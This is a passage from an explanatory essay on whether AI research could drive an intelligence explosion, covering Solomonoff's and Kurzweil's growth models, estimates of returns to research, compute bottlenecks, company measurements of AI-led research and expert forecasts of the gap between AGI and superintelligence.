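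Dividing the second equation by the first shows how x depends on c, namely x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years to infinity in that case, 11.11 years for an R of 0.1, and 21.51 years for an R of 0.01. Solving the equation gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop.

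With R at 0.1, the community needs more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after almost ten years and a hundred times just over a year later. For about half of that time, the growth would not look like an explosion.

To estimate when this would happen, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the whole computer science community. Those machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 but, with the price halving every four years, about $100 million in 2025. A budget of $10 million a year would make R equal to 0.1, so the model would reach infinity around 2036. He claimed only that the community would have grown at least a hundredfold by then.

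These dates assumed that the software would be ready, which Solomonoff considered the greater uncertainty. He thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years. The first machine near the human level would then work in selected fields, such as mathematics and science. He allowed about ten years to build 10,000 copies and another eleven to go far beyond the human community. His hyperbolic model therefore put about two decades between the first human-level machine and a vastly superhuman research community, longer than Kurzweil's sixteen years.

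Computing power per dollar has doubled more than twice as fast as Solomonoff assumed, by Kurzweil's figures. Solomonoff also assumed a flat budget, whereas Genewein and colleagues report substantial growth in spending. Both changes would shorten the gap in his equations. After finishing the paper, Solomonoff added that he might have underestimated the price of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of three to ten. But he thought he had probably overestimated how much hardware would match the human community, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than people can in words.

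### Why growth leaves the curve before infinity

Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations stop being valid near that date. He most doubted the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Like Kurzweil's law, that assumption depends on a supply of new technologies. He foresaw enough of them to lower costs by a few more orders of magnitude, but wrote that beyond that there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

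In the worked example, with a = 1.2, W would double about every five days by the time it had grown a billionfold. AI might fall behind this curve long before then. Once W had grown about 700-fold, it would have to double in less than three months, the time Forethought gives for training a leading model. From that point, AI could stay on the curve only if each training run more than doubled W, or if developers found improvements that needed no new run. Growth that depended on new chip factories would fall behind even earlier.

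Thinking faster doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for equipment. Yudkowsky imagines human engineers who need ten years of thought to make their next advance in chips. If they ran as software at a thousand times human speed, they would finish in under four days. But if they were waiting for a furnace to heat up or a robot arm to move, they would have to speed up the equipment too. He therefore suggests that where equipment is the bottleneck, the research curve should measure progress in sensors and manipulators instead of computing speed.

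Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth far short of the singularity, so it follows an S-shaped curve that steepens and then levels off. They consider it unknown at what point AI research would slow in this way, since its automation has only just begun.

An S-shaped curve is compatible with an intelligence explosion, since it could level off after a thousandfold gain or a trillionfold one. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite. Growth is therefore finite in both accounts, which differ on how it proceeds before it reaches its limits.

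### The two accounts compared

The growth laws don't determine whether people merge with the machines. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (The Futurist, 2006), J. Storrs Hall objects that Kurzweil "finesses" the problem of runaway AI by assuming that engineers will model machines on human brains, giving them built-in human values. Hall thinks this approach is wise but fears that there is a shortcut without that safeguard. His worry has some support, since engineers didn't model today's systems on scanned brains.

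People could also improve themselves recursively. Yudkowsky illustrates an intelligence explosion with a group of humans who have brain-computer interfaces and design the next generation of interfaces. Growth could therefore follow either a recursive curve or Kurzweil's smooth one, whether people merge with machines, as Kurzweil expects, or the machines remain separate.

Testing the accounts requires comparing the growth of AI before and after machines take over the research, while controlling for other inputs. Effective compute could jump because investors doubled their spending, or its growth could slow because a government banned the work, and neither change would confirm or refute recursion.

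| | Kurzweil | The recursive account |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Cheaper computing, through better tools and growing resources | AI research done by AI |
| Trigger | None; the same trend continues throughout | AI takes over enough research for each improvement to bring on the next |
| Role of AGI | A milestone on the curve, which his calculation of 2045 doesn't use | The cause of superintelligence, or a product of the loop if a narrower AI researcher starts it |
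| Length of the gap | Superintelligence in the 2030s, soon after human-level AI; sixteen years to the Singularity | Anything from weeks to decades, depending on the returns to research and the delays in each cycle |
| End state | People merge with their machines | Usually machines separate from people, though enhanced people could also run the loop |
| What would refute it | A long stall in computing power per dollar with no new paradigm, or a lasting break in the trend once machines do the research | AI does nearly all AI research, nobody holds it back, and progress still doesn't accelerate |

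## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems that can do AI research, and each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which leaves harder ones for later. Economists who study innovation weigh these two effects with a single number, the returns to research, or r. Research that AI carries out keeps speeding up if r is above 1, but progress slows after an initial burst if r is below 1.

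### The model behind r

The model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. The left side of the equation is its percentage growth rate.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. It is usually lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results.
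- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as good.

While people do the research, research effort E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency A doubles the number of artificial researchers those chips can run, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and growth is hyperbolic.

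Researchers can estimate r from periods when people did the research. If software grows at a steady percentage rate, the gain from extra research effort must offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. That makes r the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles.

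*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two copies need three months to write the next six papers, and then four copies need four and a half months to write eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows, and r is about 0.6. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, all the doublings together fit within eight months, and r is about 1.7. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of copies grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

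The next table assumes that the first doubling after AI takes over research lasts one month.

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thirtyfold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2.6 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
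| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

How much r matters depends on how far apart AGI and superintelligence are. A thirtyfold gain might be enough to get from one to the other under Aguirre's definitions, and it would take less than a year even if r were 0.7. The definitions of Genewein and colleagues put the two at least a factor of 100,000 apart. A gain that large would take more than thirty years if r were 0.7 and less than four months if r were 2.

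### Estimates of r

Most estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, or rely on its data. Epoch AI usually measures how much less computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and compares this with growth in the number of researchers. In 2025 it published new estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models such an explosion using an estimate for image recognition.

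Two papers from the autumn of 2026 add values of r for language models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that algorithms and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r exactly 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on the falling cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test.

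| Source | Data | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | Not stated |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
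| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | Not stated |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Eth and Davidson use their judgement to adjust the earlier figures. They allow up to a doubling of r because different kinds of improvement multiply one another, and perhaps another doubling because efficiency figures don't count new abilities. Their best guess for r is then 1 to 4. But the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and this growth may have produced some of the progress attributed to researchers. They therefore lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

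The estimates agree with one another partly because they share data. Davidson and Houlden write that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 work by Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of research input and output are very imperfect. Headcount, for example, gives a new recruit the same weight as a leading scientist and includes staff who do no research.

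Output is even harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The low figure, for small models, comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who rebuilt older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on model size. The remaining gain was only about 2.6-fold in eleven years, which would put r near 0.1. Nobody can tell from such data whether r is above or below 1.

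### More copies or more abilities

The basic model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single r with two, one for efficiency and one for capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the research tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

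Acceleration requires high returns on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, millions of artificial researchers finish their part of the work and wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same number of artificial researchers take on more and more tasks, so each task gets less attention.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Tadepalli uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

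The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and a fall of about 6 percent in its return would take it below the threshold of 1. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 runs. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. It shows how little can be concluded from the data. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate at which efficiency improves.

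His capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. This is doubtful because AI capability is jagged, and a short task that requires good judgement may be harder for AI than a long one that requires only code. In his model, AI also never automates research completely, and a machine with better research taste than any human counts only as an efficient worker. Such a machine is central to forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's, so his model may miss a route to an explosion.

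### The compute bottleneck

Artificial researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and Tadepalli leaves these out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a company with far more researchers can get much more done with the same chips. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more chips, just as extra drivers carry no passengers without more taxis.

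Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) was the first attempt to measure this elasticity for leading AI companies. In its baseline model, chips and researchers appear to be strong substitutes, so a software explosion could go ahead. In its alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments at the scale of the leading AI models, the elasticity is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research computing and wages. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which called their findings inconclusive in its paper.

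The two results differ because each implies that different experiments are useful. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 small experiments a month or ten at full size. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run 10,000 of the small experiments a month. But a full-size experiment uses as much computing as the company can spare for one model, so it can still run only ten. Better researchers would choose those ten more carefully, but that is a much smaller gain.

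Eth and Davidson expect AI to find ways around the shortage of computing power. One way is to experiment on smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop experiments once the result is clear, and concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as giving a finished model better tools. Eth and Davidson concede that these methods might still be slower than having more chips, and that returns to research could fall faster if the hardware is fixed. In the past, each new generation of chips made new ideas practical to try, and some of those ideas may have been easy to find.

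Gundlach and colleagues' results add to this concern. If most new algorithms help only in larger models, an AI that invented excellent ones on fixed hardware could not benefit from them until it had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that new algorithms mostly help larger models because companies were planning to build such models and had little reason to look for algorithms that work best at a constant size. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would look for those algorithms instead, but nobody knows how many exist.

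Training takes time as well as chips. A company whose training efficiency rose thirtyfold could split the gain, finishing each run in a third of the time while using ten times the effective compute. Eth and Davidson therefore think training time would delay a software explosion more than prevent it. A company can also spend its growing revenue on more chips, adding the slower hardware loops that Forethought describes.

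### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is unusual enough to need strong evidence, and that neither Good nor his successors provide it. He also gives reasons to expect that growth will not keep accelerating: good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources are limited, and exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance.

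Research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because r already accounts for that difficulty. Chips are the usual example. The number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law has risen 18-fold since the 1970s, which is a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or twenty times in forty years, so r for chips was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson report estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips, though both may be too high. With such returns, the industry would have accelerated if chips had designed their own successors, but people designed them, so growth stayed roughly exponential.

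Linear gains in performance don't rule out an intelligence explosion either. A model's score may rise only with the logarithm of its computing power, but the loop depends on how much research each extra point makes possible. Thorstad's point about evidence is harder to answer, because he asks for far more than the estimates of r provide, which is only that an explosion is plausible. The estimates lie on both sides of 1, and most of them leave out the need for experiments.

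In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet instead pointed to self-improving systems that already exist, such as science, which produces instruments and methods that help scientists make further discoveries. Although the number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially, Chollet judged that scientific progress has been roughly linear. He argued that growth makes further progress harder, because more researchers have to coordinate with one another and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

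The reply is that the feedback loop in science depends on human brains. A discovery in physics doesn't let a physicist think twice as fast or copy herself, whereas more efficient AI software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers. This answers only part of the objection, because artificial researchers would also have to coordinate and could duplicate one another's work. A low λ would represent these problems. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale of the graph.

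Chollet also argued that intelligence develops through contact with an environment, so a mind can't become generally brilliant by redesigning itself in isolation. The 2026 essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* similarly argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them, which only slow and expensive work in the real world can provide. Automated research inside a data centre would therefore not quickly produce an intelligence that is superhuman in every field.

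This argument is weakest for AI research, because its problems arise inside a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by distinguishing the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work requires. Narrow ability alone can sustain the loop of self-improvement, so AI could improve rapidly at programming but slowly at medicine or management, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

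A narrow loop, in which AI improves only part of the research process, could also stop producing gains. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the cost of training would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

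### What companies and outside groups have measured

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's work, but that an AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues quote some of its figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

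Anthropic followed this in September with an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Its staff sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the time people spend on it. Anthropic's own models helped rate how far AI had automated each category. Under human supervision, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, the company reported no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

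The two results are compatible. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else continued at its old speed, research would go only about 35 percent faster. This is an application of Amdahl's law, which calculates how much speeding up one part of a system speeds up the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it. As in the earlier example of a ten-step process, the largest gains would come from automating the last human steps.

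Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and reasoned as follows:

1. A one-point rise in the index increases research effort by some percentage.
2. With an r of 1, algorithms eventually become more efficient by the same percentage.
3. An improvement of about 15 percent in algorithms adds one point to the index.
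4. So the loop sustains itself if each point increases research effort by at least 15 percent.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, while 15 percent a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

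This conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent a point, and the 9 percent would just exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point over the same range. People in both surveys were judging their own productivity, and productivity gains on individual tasks increase total research effort by less, since research also depends on chips.

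Anthropic's estimate is also disputed over how much AI must raise productivity before overall progress doubles. The company calculated that this would take about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. If five is right, a true fourfold gain would already come close to doubling the pace of progress, so either the gain is smaller than the staff believe or the acceleration has nearly begun.

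| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research that Claude leads | Under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic |
| Staff productivity with Claude | About four times as high | Anthropic's staff |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Workers whom METR surveyed |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many as in 2024 | Anthropic |
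| Share of research computing that runs AI coding tools | A hundred times as large after six months | OpenAI |
| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days since 2023 | METR |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Up 14 to 16 points a year since 2024 | Epoch AI |

The first five results are self-reported and describe how much companies use AI or how much it seems to help. Only METR's horizon and Epoch AI's index are outside measurements of AI's abilities, and both show less dramatic change. The horizon began to grow faster, but METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours, a level that Mythos reached in the spring of 2026. The horizon therefore can't show what has happened since Claude began to lead much of Anthropic's research.

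Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since it sped up in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues treat a 15-point rise in the index as equivalent to about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware, spending and algorithms together produce about that much growth each year. Ordinary growth would therefore raise the index by about 15 points a year, which is roughly its current pace, without any extra contribution from AI accelerating its own research. AI taking over research can't easily explain the 2024 speed-up either, because Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026.

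A single model can give a misleading impression of the trend. Mythos was a large advance, but *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that it may simply be a larger model than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. The analysis adds that Anthropic's internal version of the index may be too generous. The writer Ramez Naam recalculated the score with Claude's help and got a less impressive result, but the analysis found possible errors in his graph. In a later essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

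A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others includes tentative upward extrapolations of the trends, in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations and Naam's flat results both concern what AI can do in research. Neither provides a value for r, which determines what would happen after AI took over the work.

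### Results that would favour a trend or a loop

A faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would not be enough to show that AI research was sustaining its own acceleration, because companies might have bought more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number, similar to the reproduction number for infections, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to further improvement larger than itself. AI could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic starts with a few cases. It could also progress quickly without reaching that point.

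The clearest evidence for an accelerating loop would be a growth rate that kept rising while computing and staff grew no faster than before. Another sign would be an increase in how much extra research each point on the index makes possible, from Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 percent to 15 percent or more. They think this figure is already rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

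A steady trend would be more likely if Claude led most of Anthropic's research and the index still rose by about 15 points a year, provided that the supply of chips and researchers hadn't slowed. Evidence that new algorithms help only in larger models would also support a steady trend. Anthropic considers an intermediate outcome possible. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps improving, people still choose the direction, and 100 employees could do the work of 10,000 or more. Progress on that path could be very fast, but human decisions would still limit it.

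AI companies already have much of the information that could distinguish these cases. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. The best way to test the compute bottleneck would be to randomly vary how much labour and computing research teams receive, but this would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

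## How long forecasters expect the gap to last

Until companies publish such data, estimates of the time between AGI and superintelligence will rest mostly on judgement. Some forecasters estimate that time directly. Others give a separate date for each stage, and working out the gap from those dates is harder than it looks.

### Good, Vinge and Moravec

In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Neither gave a separate date for human-level machines, so their forecasts don't imply a gap.

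According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach the human level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 1999 he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040 and expected machines to far surpass people by 2050. The gap between those two stages is about ten years, compared with sixteen between Kurzweil's two dates, though Kurzweil's second date is for a merger with machines. Moravec had moved his human-level date by thirty years, about three times the length of that gap. The AI Futures Project still thinks his forecasts and Kurzweil's have held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said.

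### Why subtracting one date from another can mislead

In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 participants in an AGI conference when machines would have an even chance of passing three tests. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers as 2030 for a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The five-year difference between the last two dates does not necessarily mean that these people expected AI to take five years to get from ordinary conversation to the best human science.

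The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely:

| | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| Second case | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Third case | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |
| Median | 2040 | 2045 | 1 year |

The median dates for AGI and superintelligence are five years apart, but the median gap is one year. The median AGI date, 2040, comes from the second case and the median superintelligence date, 2045, comes from the first, so subtracting them gives a gap that occurs in none of the three cases. Subtracting the median dates can also understate the median gap. If superintelligence came in 2041, 2041 and 2065 instead, the median dates would be only a year apart, while the gaps would be 11, 1 and 15 years, with a median of 11.

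Averages don't have this problem. In the table, the average dates are five years and eight months apart, which is also the average gap. But a few very late answers can make an average much later. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and the median year they gave for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, while the average was 2081.

Subtracting one date from the other doesn't show how the two are related, and forecasters disagree about that. In the AI Futures Project's model, runs in which AI automates coding early also tend to have a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, is not sure this is right. He suspects that if the critical abilities arrive late, companies will have so much computing power by then that superintelligence will follow extremely fast, as in the last two cases of the table.

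### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom avoided the problem by asking about the gap itself. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 responses. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their first milestone because "AGI" and "singularity" would have associated the survey with particular groups. They defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

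Respondents then had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that, within two years of that point and within thirty, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. The four groups differed widely:

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
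|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Participants of two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |

Participants in the AGI conferences were the largest and most confident group, and they did much to raise the overall figure to 75 percent. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years after HLMI was no more than 50 percent. Müller and Bostrom's statement that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI therefore describes the whole sample better than its most prominent members.

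Two probabilities don't fix a median gap, but they suggest that the typical respondent expected a wait of roughly a decade or two. If the chance of superintelligence rises from 10 to 75 percent by the same amount each year, it passes 50 percent about nineteen years after HLMI. If it rises by the same amount each time the wait doubles, it passes 50 percent after about eleven years.

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to check these results. He asked only when superintelligence would arrive, with four possible answers from "in the next 10 years" to "never", so the poll doesn't measure how long they expected the gap to last.

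AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also asked about a thirty-year period, but with more demanding milestones. The first was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to outperform people at every task without their help. The second was machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of reaching the second within thirty years of the first.

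The same respondents gave an 80 percent chance that, within thirty years of HLMI, machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example tenfold. Apparently many of them could imagine a tenfold acceleration without machines vastly better than people, perhaps because HLMI could run in very large numbers. The median respondent was undecided about a stated argument for an intelligence explosion. In 2022, 54 percent gave it at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct, up only slightly from 51 percent in 2016, although language models had gone from a research topic to products in that time.

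AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, and the answers depended heavily on the wording of the milestone. According to the AI Futures Project, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that does every task better than people could presumably also do every job. That difference is longer than most forecasts of the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The answers also changed considerably depending on whether researchers were given a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse.

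### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and revise the forecast later. In December 2021 a user called casens (2021) posted the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, about the time from the first weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025 the median forecast from 332 people was 32.6 months.

Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median forecast of 42.2 months in November 2024, when it had 283 forecasters, and 29.9 months in July 2025. This change is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In July 2025 they gave a quarter of the probability to gaps under about eight months and a quarter to gaps over ten years, including 12 percent to gaps over fifty years. These probabilities imply an average gap of at least eight years, more than three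 times the median.

An older Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is about a "superintelligent oracle" instead, meaning a system that answers questions and doesn't act on its own. The median forecast was 19.1 months in early 2025 and 21.2 months by the end of October. So forecasters expected to wait about a year less for an oracle than for "superintelligent AI" in general. The two groups of forecasters may differ, but the order makes sense, since an oracle needs fewer abilities.

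There is little to discipline these forecasts. Casens's question closes in 2150, so many participants will never find out how well they did.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have made several forecasts of when two of their milestones will arrive. The automated coder can replace a company's programmers, and TED-AI is their closest equivalent to AGI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their January medians for TED-AI, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts for both milestones earlier.

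| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Automated coder | TED-AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | About 1 year |
| Lifland | January 2026 | 2032 | January 2035 | Nearly 3 years |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | About 3 years |

The dates moved by about a year and a half in three months, but the differences between them hardly changed. These are differences between medians, so they are only a rough guide to the gap either man expects. They also stop at TED-AI, so they don't cover the time from there to superintelligence.

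In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three, which puts his median gap at under three years. The model's figures were 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised them because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing, and because companies with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs less computing power.

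In the model, superintelligence can also follow soon after the automated coder without runaway feedback. With Lifland's settings, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last in 38 percent of simulations, while superintelligence arrives within three years of the automated coder in 43 percent. So at least 5 percent of simulations reach superintelligence within three years without that kind of acceleration, helped by growth in computing power and further automation of coding.

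In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and a somewhat slower takeoff. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in the earlier model, companies could benefit from software improvements without first training a new system on them, and that adding the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The team also has a new way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI already speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI makes coders at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that is about May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study measured a gain of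 only 4 to 20 percent, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

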